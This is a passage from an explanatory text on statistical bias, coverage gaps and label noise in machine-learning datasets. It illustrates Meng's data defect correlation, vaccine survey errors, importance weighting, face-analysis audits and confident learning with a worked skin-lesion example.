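This is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the data were collected, as long as the recorded values are correct. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation, meaning the correlation between whether a unit is in the dataset and the value of its outcome.

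Take a yes/no question on which the population splits evenly, so that σ is 0.5. If f is 1% and ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 points. A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting the two errors equal gives the effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would be as accurate:

effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 400

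This formula does not include the size of the population. With the same f and ρ, 10,000 records from a population of a million are worth about 400 random ones, and so are 2.3 million records from the 231 million Americans who could vote in 2016. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million random answers is under 0.1 percentage points, so anyone who treats the data as random will be very confident in a wrong figure. Meng calls this false confidence, which grows with the size of the dataset, the Big Data Paradox.

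A correlation of 0.005 is quite a strong bias at a 1% sampling rate. It arises if 0.95% of one side's supporters respond and 1.05% of the other side's do, which makes the second group about 10% more likely to respond. In random samples from a population of 231 million, the typical correlation is about 0.00007.

Collecting more data raises f and so lowers √((1 − f)/f), but ρ usually changes too, so the error may not fall. If the pollster in the example collects ten times as many answers in the same way, the response rates become 9.5% and 10.5%, ρ rises to 0.017, and the error is still 2.5 points. Size does help when a dataset covers most of the population, though few training sets come close to that. Meng compares a 1% survey in which 60% of people respond with administrative records on 80% of the population. The records give the better average unless their correlation is more than about 26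 times the survey's.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has R = 1. For an election poll, it can be calculated afterwards from the official result. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a survey of 60,000 Americans who had been matched to the adult population on attributes such as gender and race. After an adjustment for turnout, the correlation between answering the survey and voting for Donald Trump in 2024 was −0.0030, compared with the −0.0045 that Meng found for 2016. Matching on recorded attributes had not removed the bias.

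State samples of between 85 and 4,222 people had effective sizes of only 12 to 22. Those figures probably overstate the damage from selection, since they include respondents who didn't vote. Chooi also showed that outside information can help, since subtracting the error implied by the 2016 correlation cut the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. This works only if the bias stays similar from one election to the next.

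### A test on vaccine surveys

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, which *Nature* published, had a rare chance to check large surveys against a known answer. In early 2021, three online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting first doses. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran one survey with Facebook, the Census Bureau ran another, and the pollster Ipsos ran a much smaller one for the news site Axios. All three estimates were too high by mid-May:

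| Survey | Responses | Error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points | 9 |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | 14 points | 13 |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | 140 |

The last column gives the effective sample size, (0.5 / error)², which follows from the formula for a random sample's typical error. It roughly agrees with Bradley and colleagues, who put the Facebook survey's effective size in April below 10. Expressing the error this way shows how little the other 249,990 answers added.

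The Facebook survey invited active users through their news feeds. Its organisers weighted the answers by age, gender and a few other attributes, but not by education or race. Adults with no education beyond high school were 39% of the population but 21% of the weighted sample, and they were less likely to have been vaccinated. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Ipsos wave by only age and gender, its error rose from one point to two, while the Facebook survey was 11 points off in the same period. They conclude that careful recruitment matters at least as much as weighting. A small survey is not necessarily careful, though, since two of three other small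 or medium-sized surveys also missed the official figure.

Surveys in other countries had similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, was off by 37 points on average, while a survey a tenth of its size was off by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from the official rate, and 24 of those were too high.

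Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey, replied to an early version of the American analysis in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to compare places and follow trends, and a bias that is similar everywhere largely cancels out in a comparison. In their simulations, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did on 27 March, one of its worst dates, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

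Their case is strong on rankings. Bradley and colleagues themselves report that the survey's agreement with the official ranking of the states rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May, where 1 is a perfect match. The case is weaker on trends, because the survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that the error could grow this way without any change in who responds. If people willing to be vaccinated are more likely to answer, the gap between respondents and everyone else widens as those people get their vaccines. They also note that some people may have answered untruthfully or misread the question, and the identity cannot separate such errors from selection.

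Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias*, tested whether selection on vaccination itself could account for the errors. Between 6.6% and 7.8% of the households that the Census Bureau approached had responded. Andridge predicted each respondent's vaccination from age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, then used census totals to measure how far the respondents' average prediction was from the population's. Multiplying this gap by a number that depends on the selection mechanism gives the gap in vaccination on an underlying scale. If r is the correlation between prediction and vaccination, the multiplier is r when selection depends only on the recorded attributes, 1 when it depends equally on the attributes and vaccination, and 1/r when it depends only on vaccination. For r = 0.5, roughly the highest value in the data, the gap in vaccination is between half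 and twice the gap in predictions.

The right multiplier can't be determined from the data, so Andridge averaged over all of them. The resulting ranges contained the official figure in every wave of both surveys, and for the Facebook survey the midpoint was always close to it. For the Census survey, assuming that only recorded attributes mattered gave nearly the same wrong answer as the Bureau's own weights. These results make selection on the outcome a plausible explanation, although they don't rule out untruthful answers. They also show that outside totals can provide only the direction of the bias and a range. For vaccine hesitancy, which has no official count, the ranges were 30 to 40 points wide.

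### From averages to trained models

Meng's identity concerns averages, whereas a trained model makes a separate prediction for each case. But teams also need some averages from a model, and the identity applies fully to those.

For example, sampling bias can distort the error rate measured on a test set. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 20% of the lesions in the target population, and the lesions it gets right are 1.25 times as likely to enter the test set as those it gets wrong, perhaps because the clinics' pictures are well lit. The measured error rate is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.25) = 16.7%, which is 3.3 points too low. A random sample of about 144 cases would typically be off by the same amount, so the hospital group's 2,000 test photographs estimate the error rate about as accurately as 144 random ones. Adding another 20,000 from the same clinics would barely improve the estimate.

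Selection that depends on the outcome similarly distorts predicted probabilities. In the earlier example, where cancers were three times as likely to reach the clinics, a model that predicted from age alone would learn risks of 5.8% and 25% where the true ones are 2% and 10%. More photographs would only make it learn the wrong risks more precisely. The two age groups would still be in the right order, because the selection multiplies the odds of cancer by three for every patient. The model could therefore still work if it only had to put the most urgent patients first, much as the Facebook survey could rank states. If the factor varied between kinds of patient, the order could change too. A registry's figure for the overall cancer rate would make it possible to work out how much to divide the odds by.

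The identity applies least when selection depends only on the features that the model uses, since a flexible model with enough examples of every kind can learn from data in skewed proportions. In practice, selection seldom depends on those features alone. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (2022) lists several cases in which a model may do badly after ordinary training, such as when it is built on online health surveys or moved to a hospital with different patients. It proposes a training method meant to be robust to potential sampling bias.

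### Importance weighting

Importance weighting applies the earlier age correction to training. Each example gets a weight equal to its frequency in the target population divided by its frequency in the dataset, and training minimises the weighted average error. This works because, as Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) state in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, the weighted average error over the dataset equals the plain average error over the target population. The result holds only if the answer for given features is the same in the dataset and the target population, and every kind of case in the target population has some chance of appearing in the dataset.

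Suppose that 2,000 of the hospital group's photographs came from phones and 8,000 from clinic cameras, while family doctors will use phones 80% of the time. The group has two models to choose between:

| | Clinic camera | Phone | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dataset | 80% | 20% | | |
| Share in use | 20% | 80% | | |
| Weight | 0.25 | 4 | | |
| Model A's error | 10% | 30% | 14% | 26% |
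| Model B's error | 15% | 20% | 16% | 19% |

The plain average favours model A. The weighted average favours model B and matches the error that doctors would see.

Weighting reduces precision, because the phone photographs now determine most of the result. An older formula for effective sample size, which measures this loss but ignores bias, is n / (1 + the variance of the weights), for weights that average 1. Here it gives 10,000 / 3.25, or about 3,100.

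The weights are known when the data were sampled under a survey plan, the case that *Learning from Survey Training Samples* (2016) analyses. Otherwise the team has to estimate them, for instance with a classifier like the one in the previous section, which distinguishes the dataset from a sample of the target population. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of photographs from the two sources and gives a photograph probability p of coming from the target population, the photograph's weight is p / (1 − p).

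The irrelevant differences that such a classifier picks up make the weights erratic without improving the model. Jiao and colleagues therefore first train a network to compress each example to the features that predict the answer, and compute the weights from those features. Their method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets. They also note an older result that unweighted training is more efficient when the model can represent the true relation, because weighting then only adds noise.

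Weighting the training data may not change the final model when a large neural network can fit every training example perfectly, because the network has no need to trade one group against another. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. They weighted by label, which is closely related to weighting by features. Without weights, the network told the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it learned all four at a similar pace and had made balanced progress by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the weighted and unweighted versions eventually reach the same solution. A team that weights its training data may therefore gain little unless it stops training early, a limit that does not apply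 to weighting a test set.

Teams can also add a selection mechanism when they train on a chosen subset of their data to save computing. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested five policies for choosing such subsets on ten benchmarks with misleading correlations. Scoring examples by how the network learned them carried a higher risk of worsening the bias than scoring them by their embeddings. Some methods that favoured difficult examples produced less biased subsets, but the models trained on them were not reliably better across groups.

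Weighting cannot make up for a group that is absent from the data. If the clinics took no phone photographs, the weight for phones would be 0.8 divided by zero, and there would be no photograph to attach it to. The software would still run without an error, because the camera photographs would all get a weight of 0.2. An auditor can catch this by checking that the weights average about 1, since an average of 0.2 means that 80% of the target population is missing. The check fails if someone has already rescaled the weights to average 1, as is common in surveys. The remedy in *Fuck the Algorithm* is to add examples from the missing group.

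A few examples are hardly better. With 10 phone photographs among the 10,000, each would get a weight of 800, and the effective sample size would be about 16. A wrong label on one of the 10 would carry 8% of the total training weight.

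## Coverage: groups and conditions with too few examples

Coverage means having enough examples of every group or condition that matters, whatever its share of the population. A dataset can lack coverage even if it mirrors the population. Suppose the hospital group's 10,000 photographs accurately represent its target patients, of whom 4% have dark skin, 10% are over 75 and 5% have a melanoma. If the three attributes are unrelated, the expected number of photographs showing a melanoma on dark skin in a patient over 75 is 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 2. About one in seven random samples of this size would contain none. The attributes are actually related, since melanoma is rarer on dark skin and more common in old age, but the count would still be tiny.

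Two photographs are too few to teach a model anything reliable about such patients or to measure its error on them. Adding more patients at random would be slow, because it would take about 150,000 photographs to get 30 of this kind.

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) suggests a minimum of roughly 30 examples per group, citing a survey researchers' rule of 20 to 50 people for each minor subgroup. Thirty is a small number for a test set. If a model is right on 80% of 30 cases, the standard error of that figure is about seven percentage points.

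### Searching for uncovered combinations

Asudeh and colleagues also worked out how to find the gaps when there are many attributes. They describe a group by a pattern, which fixes the values of some attributes and allows any value for the others. "Darker skin, any age, any camera" and "darker skin, 60 or over, phone" are both patterns. A pattern is uncovered if fewer records match it than a threshold the auditor sets.

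If a pattern is uncovered, every narrower pattern inside it is uncovered too, and listing them all would only make the result harder to read. The auditor therefore searches for maximal uncovered patterns, which become covered if any one condition is removed.

Take the earlier dataset that matched the population on age and on skin tone but had no older patients with darker skin, and add the type of camera:

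| Skin | Age | Clinic camera | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | Under 60 | 4,100 | 900 |
| Lighter | 60 or over | 1,920 | 1,080 |
| Darker | Under 60 | 1,980 | 20 |
| Darker | 60 or over | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 30, a search from the top down goes like this:

1. All 10,000 photographs match the pattern with nothing fixed, so it passes.
2. Six patterns fix one attribute. The smallest, darker skin and phone, have 2,000 photographs each, so all six pass.
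3. Twelve patterns fix two attributes. Darker skin with age 60 or over has no photographs, and darker skin with phone has 20. Both fail, and both are maximal because each of their conditions passes on its own.
4. Eight patterns fix all three attributes. The search skips the three that lie inside the failed pairs and counts the other five, which all pass.

The auditor then has two gaps to consider instead of five overlapping ones. This reduction matters more as the number of attributes grows. Ten attributes with four values each make about 9.8 million patterns, because each attribute can take any of its four values or stay open. Asudeh and colleagues also describe a search that starts from the full combinations and adds up their counts. A faster search moves from broad patterns to narrower ones until it meets an uncovered pattern, climbs to the widest uncovered pattern above it, and then skips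 everything directly above or below that one. No method is fast in every case, because the number of maximal patterns can itself grow exponentially.

Even a modest dataset can have a long list of uncovered patterns. A dataset of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes had several thousand maximal uncovered patterns at a threshold of 50. Only one of them fixed a single attribute, and fewer than 40 fixed two. Asudeh and colleagues therefore suggest covering the broad patterns first and having an expert rule out combinations that are impossible or don't matter.

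One new record can help to fill several gaps. Filling the two gaps in the table separately would require 40 photographs, but 30 photographs of older patients with darker skin would fill both if at least ten came from phones. Even then, at least one of the two cameras would have fewer than 30 photographs of these patients, so the auditor has to decide how specific a combination of characteristics to cover.

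Asudeh and colleagues tested the effect of a coverage gap using the criminal records of 6,889 people, published by the news organisation ProPublica. They looked at sex, age, race and marital status. Each value of these attributes appeared in at least ten records, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of them pairs of values. Only two people were both widowed and Hispanic, and both had reoffended, so a model could easily learn that all such people reoffend.

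They then trained a decision tree to predict reoffending and varied the number of Hispanic women in the training data from 0 to 80. Accuracy on Hispanic women was below 50% when the training data had none and rose as they added more, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% because the dataset had only 100 Hispanic women. The evidence for a threshold of 40 is thin, though, since they measured accuracy on only 20 women and each one counted for five percentage points.

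### Coverage without attribute columns

The hospital group's files don't record lighting or hair over a lesion, and web pages don't record dialect. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* describes how to look for gaps in image data without this information. Similar images have nearby embeddings, so the auditor looks for images whose embeddings have few neighbours. The same approach works for text, using embeddings from a language model.

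One method counts the neighbours within a fixed radius:

r = (1/√π) × (2k × Γ(d/2 + 1) / n)^(1/d)

Here n is the number of images, d is the number of values in each embedding, k is the required number of neighbours, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A ball of this radius has a volume of 2k/n, so it would hold about 2k images if they were spread evenly through a cube of volume 1. An image with fewer than k neighbours therefore has less than half the expected number.

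This method fails for long embeddings. With 10,000 images, k = 20 and 512 values per embedding, the radius is about 5.5, but two random points in the cube are typically about 9.2 apart. Nearly all of the ball lies outside the cube, so the method would flag every image even if the dataset were evenly spread. An auditor would have to compress each embedding to a few values before using the method.

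DataEval's other method measures the distance from each image to its k-th nearest neighbour and flags a chosen percentage with the largest distances. This works better on uneven data, which is the usual case. But if the percentage is 1%, it flags 100 of the 10,000 photographs regardless of coverage. It is useful for ranking images for a person to inspect, but it can't show that a dataset's coverage is adequate.

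Both methods look only at the neighbourhoods of images already in the dataset, so if the clinics never took a phone photograph, there is no isolated phone photograph to flag. DataEval gives the example of vehicle images from urban, suburban and rural areas, all taken in daylight, which could look well covered with no night images. It also suggests measuring how many dimensions of the embedding the data effectively use. If the images vary equally in 64 directions out of 512, the score is 64/512, or 12.5%. A low score suggests that the images are too alike, but it doesn't identify what is missing. The hospital group could learn more by collecting a few hundred photographs taken by family doctors and checking which of them lie far from everything in the dataset.

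The results also depend on the network that makes the embeddings. If it learned mostly from pictures of lighter skin, it may place very different lesions on darker skin close together, and that region will look well covered even if it isn't.

### How a group's error falls as its count grows

A threshold such as 30 treats all groups alike, but some groups need more examples than others. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error on group g as

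error_g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total. The constants σ_g and τ_g set how much the error depends on each of these counts, p and q set how fast it falls, and δ_g is the error that remains however much data there is. The total matters because groups can share most of what a model has to learn. If two groups differ only by a constant amount, for instance, the model needs a group's own examples to learn that constant but can learn everything else from both.

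Suppose that darker skin makes up 4% of the hospital group's target patients, and that for both skin tones σ² and τ² are 2, p and q are ½, and δ is 5%. With 10,000 photographs, the formula gives:

| Split | Darker | Lighter | Error, darker | Error, lighter | Average error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 400 | 9,600 | 17.0% | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| Lowest average error | 1,073 | 8,927 | 13.1% | 9.1% | 9.3% |
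| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Compared with the proportional split, the equal split raises the majority's error by 0.8 points and lowers the minority's by more than seven. The average barely changes, so a team that watches only the average would see little reason to prefer any of the three splits.

The middle row comes from Rolf and colleagues, who proved that average error is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to (population share × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)). If σ is the same for all groups, any group smaller than an equal share should get at least its population share. Training data that mirror the population therefore don't always give the lowest average error. When data are limited, an extra example from a small group can reduce that group's error by enough to outweigh its small share of the average. If the small group is much easier to learn,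 its best share can instead be below its population share.

Researchers trained models on five real datasets while varying each group's share of the training data. One dataset consisted of skin images divided by patient age, with 4,092 training images in each run. Its average error rose sharply when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the images. Across the five datasets, average error changed little over the middle range of splits, even where the errors of individual groups changed considerably.

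The fits don't consistently show that a group's own count matters more than the total. In a set of animal and vehicle photographs, the total made almost no difference. For book reviews, course records and census data, the fitted exponent for the total (q) was larger than the one for the group's count (p). For skin lesions in older patients, p was 0.20 and the total had almost no influence, so halving the error would take 32 times as many images of older patients. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading too much into such estimates, because quite different values can fit the same data.

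They also tried using the formula to plan data collection. They fitted it to a pilot of 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres and chose the split with the lowest predicted error for the worse-off genre. On average, this split did better for that genre than equal or proportional splits, without raising the overall error. But for a new dataset eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot. A hospital group that planned its collection this way would need to repeat the calculation on several random subsets of its pilot.

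The formula also assumes that adding data from any source helps, or at least does no harm. Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in the skin images, where 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from a single study that included only harmless lesions. When they left that study out, the chance that the model ranked a harmless lesion from the other studies as more suspicious than a malignant one fell from 11.0% to 9.5%.

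### Gender Shades and later audits of face analysis

In *Gender Shades*, a well-known audit of coverage, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two public datasets that researchers used to test face analysis. IJB-A, a US government dataset meant to be geographically diverse, had 500 people. In Adience, the second dataset, they could label 2,194 people. They graded one picture of each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience.

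They then built a more balanced test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined the skin types. In 2017 they ran the portraits through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female.

| Group | Share of IJB-A | Share of Adience | Share of new test set | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
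|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | | | | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The balanced test set made the gap measurable. IJB-A contained only 22 darker-skinned women, so an error rate of 20% among them would have a standard error of about nine percentage points, compared with about two for the 271 in the new set. The mix of groups in IJB-A would also have hidden the gap in the average. If Microsoft's error rate for each of the four groups had been the same on IJB-A as on the new set, its overall error on IJB-A would have been about 2.2%.

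The audit doesn't establish why the errors differed. A shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data is a plausible but undemonstrated explanation, because the companies did not disclose that data and the two datasets Buolamwini and Gebru examined were test sets. Image quality doesn't account for the whole gap, because error for darker women was still between 23.8% and 36.0% on the South African portraits, which had comparable resolution and the most consistent pose and lighting. Skin tone alone doesn't explain it either, since Face++ did best on darker men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that facial shape or ways of presenting gender may also have been less common in the training data. Companies later collected more images of the groups with high error, and Rolf and colleagues note that this often raised overall accuracy as well.

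Later audits have mostly tested face recognition, which matches a face to a known person and can therefore fail differently. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms from 99 vendors. According to ID Tech Wire, some were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the program that British police used to search their national database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports false positive rates (how often a search returned a wrong person) of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, so a breakdown by ethnicity alone would have missed a 25-fold difference. The laboratory found these gaps only in limited circumstances.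 The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that police could use at settings with no significant variation between groups.

Test sets have improved, but they still contain few examples of many groups. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas, gathered with consent and self-reported attributes. Age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone together divide the images into 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images per group. *FHIBE*, an article about the same dataset, reports that models tended to do better on younger and lighter-skinned people, though this varied by model and task.

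A dataset balanced on one attribute may be unbalanced on another. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) describes FairFace, a widely used set of face images, as balanced across seven racial groups. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) graded FairFace and other face datasets on a ten-step scale of skin tone and found that none had a significant share of the five darkest tones. A trained model did the grading, so its errors affect the counts. *Fairness is in the details* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for the make-up of face datasets, found that some of the test's conclusions changed when it ignored such prediction errors.

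### When balanced counts still leave unequal error

Many teams respond to a gap by giving each group the same number of examples. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, this equalises the error only if σ, τ, δ and the exponents are also the same for each group, and often they aren't.

In the census data on income, for example, training on equal numbers of men and women wouldn't remove the gap in error between them, because the gap comes from how varied incomes are within each group. Predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong for 10.9% of the women and 30.6% of the men. Rolf and colleagues' fit implies that a model's error on men would stay above 16% however many records it trained on.

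Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, describe medical studies in which accuracy on images of women stayed flat, and sometimes fell, as the share of women in the training data rose. To find out when a group's share matters, they took models trained on chest X-rays, skin lesions, online comments and coloured digits, and retrained the last layer on 11 datasets of equal size, in which the share of a chosen group ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

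The effect varied a great deal. On X-rays, the model was as accurate on older patients after retraining on none of them as after retraining only on them. On skin lesions, it was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its retraining data included none from that source. Three common explanations did not reliably predict these differences: the group was rare in the original training data, the model already did poorly on it, or its labels were unbalanced.

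The distance between groups in the model's embeddings did predict the effect of rebalancing them. Alloula and colleagues compared examples with the same label, such as healthy X-rays of younger and older patients, using the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap. They proved that if the distance is at most ε, then changing the groups' shares while retraining the last layer can change the accuracy on either group by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. This bound is loose, since a distance of 0.17, which they measured between high and low digits, would allow a change of 34 points. Their experiments are stronger evidence. In two large radiology models, balancing by sex or race made little difference, while balancing by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised accuracy by about three points.

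For the hospital group, this suggests checking whether to balance the data across cameras and clinics before assuming that every demographic split matters equally. The experiment doesn't show whether skin tone matters, because its skin-lesion dataset, HAM10000, doesn't record it. Even if performance is insensitive to the balance of a coarse split, such as white and non-white, there may still be a problem in a narrower group. Alloula and colleagues worry that organisations could misuse their findings to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups.

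The test also needs some images from each group. Alloula and colleagues caution that their estimates were less reliable for the skin lesions, where the smallest group had 60 images, and that small samples tend to exaggerate the distance. The hospital group had no photographs of older patients with darker skin, so it could not measure the distance for them.

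## Wrong labels: measuring and finding them

The hospital group could fill its gap with 30 new photographs of older patients with darker skin, but the photographs will help only if the diagnoses are right. Label noise means labels that are wrong by the dataset's own criteria. If the group defines the label as the laboratory's finding on a tissue sample, "benign" is an error on any photograph whose sample showed cancer, even if the doctor's guess was reasonable.

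Researchers distinguish kinds of label noise by what makes an error more likely:

- Random noise affects every label with the same probability, as when a clerk mistypes a code.
- Class-dependent noise affects some classes more than others, or turns one class mostly into a particular other one. Doctors mistake melanomas for harmless moles more often than for eczema.
- Example-dependent noise affects some cases more than others within a class, such as blurred photographs, early cancers or lesions on a skin tone that the doctor seldom sees.

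Even random label errors damage rare classes more than common ones. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 photographs show benign lesions and 1,000 show malignant ones, and a clerk flips 5% of the labels at random. Then 450 benign lesions are labelled malignant and 50 malignant ones are labelled benign. The label is wrong on 32% of the 1,400 photographs labelled malignant, compared with 0.6% of those labelled benign.

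### Errors and reasonable disagreement

Some labels are disputed without being wrong. For example, five dermatologists might look at a photograph of a flat brown patch on an 80-year-old's cheek, with no tissue sample taken, and three might call it a sun spot while two call it an early melanoma. If the label is meant to record what a dermatologist would conclude from the picture, neither answer is an error. A majority vote would store "sun spot" and lose the fact that two specialists suspected melanoma, which a family doctor would want to know. If the label is meant to record the laboratory's finding, there is a right answer, but the photograph may not contain enough information to reach it. The group could store the split (60% sun spot, 40% melanoma), pay for better evidence if it can still be obtained, or leave the case out.

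Disputed labels may well outnumber wrong ones. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI model audited the answer keys of medical questions, including 445 on which four leading models disagreed. In the end it flagged 60 of those 445. Four keys were wrong, two were out of date, 15 had an equally defensible alternative, and 39 belonged to questions that were ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

Merging several people's labels into one also affects how good a program looks. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined language models that grade other programs' work, such as summaries of computer code. When the human raters disagreed, comparing the models with the merged label often made the models appear to match or surpass people.

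### Agreement corrected for chance

Annotator agreement is how often people who label the same example independently give the same answer. The raw percentage is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two doctors each look at the same 100 lesions:

| | Doctor B: benign | Doctor B: malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: benign | 85 | 5 |
| Doctor A: malignant | 5 | 5 |

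They agree on 90 of the 100. But each calls 90% of lesions benign, so two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The low value reflects disagreement about the lesions that matter most. Of the 15 lesions that at least one doctor called malignant, both doctors called only five malignant.

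Correcting for chance agreement often lowers agreement scores substantially. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) used three language models to mark short answers, most of which were correct. In English, pairs of markers agreed on 92.8% to 96.4% of answers, but their kappas were between 0.773 and 0.897.

Kappa also depends on how common each class is, so it is a poor way to compare datasets. Two doctors who each label 95% of lesions correctly, whatever the class, and make their mistakes independently will agree 90.5% of the time. Their kappa is 0.81 if half of the lesions are malignant but 0.61 if a tenth are, although their accuracy is the same.

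And agreement isn't accuracy. Two doctors who trained in the same clinic may share a mistake, which raises their kappa.

### Estimating each annotator's error rates

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate how often each annotator errs without knowing any of the true answers. It needs several people's labels on the same examples, and it alternates between two calculations:

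1. Start with a guess at each example's true class, such as the share of annotators who chose each answer.
2. Treating those guesses as true, work out how common each class is and how often each annotator gives each answer to examples of each class.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each example belongs to each class, so that reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

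Suppose the procedure settles on 10% of lesions being malignant. Doctor A calls 95% of malignant lesions malignant, and also 1% of benign ones. Doctors B and C each do so for 60% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones. On one photograph, A says malignant while B and C say benign. The two possibilities have these weights:

malignant: 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0152

benign: 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0058

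The probability of malignancy is 0.0152 / (0.0152 + 0.0058), or about 73%. A majority vote would have recorded the lesion as benign.

Multiplying the doctors' rates like this assumes that they err independently once the true class is fixed. If B and C learned the same wrong rule, the procedure counts their agreement as evidence that they are right and may rate them as more accurate than A. It also gives each doctor one set of error rates for easy and hard photographs alike, so it can't represent example-dependent noise. To use the procedure, the hospital group would have to buy more diagnoses, since each of its photographs has only one.

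### Confident learning on ten photographs

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) works with a single label per example. It starts from a model's predicted probabilities, so the first step is to train a model that needs little compute. The model must not be trained on the examples it scores, or it may repeat their labels. The usual solution is cross-validation, which means dividing the data into four parts, training on three, predicting the fourth, and rotating until every example has a prediction.

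Suppose the cheap model gives these probabilities for ten photographs:

| Photograph | Label | Benign | Malignant | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign | 0.97 | 0.03 | Benign |
| 2 | Benign | 0.95 | 0.05 | Benign |
| 3 | Benign | 0.90 | 0.10 | Benign |
| 4 | Benign | 0.88 | 0.12 | Benign |
| 5 | Benign | 0.77 | 0.23 | Neither |
| 6 | Benign | 0.53 | 0.47 | Malignant |
| 7 | Malignant | 0.28 | 0.72 | Malignant |
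| 8 | Malignant | 0.48 | 0.52 | Malignant |
| 9 | Malignant | 0.52 | 0.48 | Malignant |
| 10 | Malignant | 0.92 | 0.08 | Benign |

The method sets a threshold for each class, the average probability of that class among the examples labelled with it. For benign this is 5.00 / 6 = 0.83, and for malignant it is 1.80 / 4 = 0.45. An example counts towards a class if its probability for that class is at least the class's threshold. If it reaches more than one threshold, it counts towards the most probable of those classes. Photographs 6 and 10 count towards a class other than their label, so their labels are suspect.

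The thresholds matter because this model rarely assigns a high probability to cancer. A simpler rule that treats the model's most likely class as the true label would flag photograph 9 as mislabeled and miss photograph 6.

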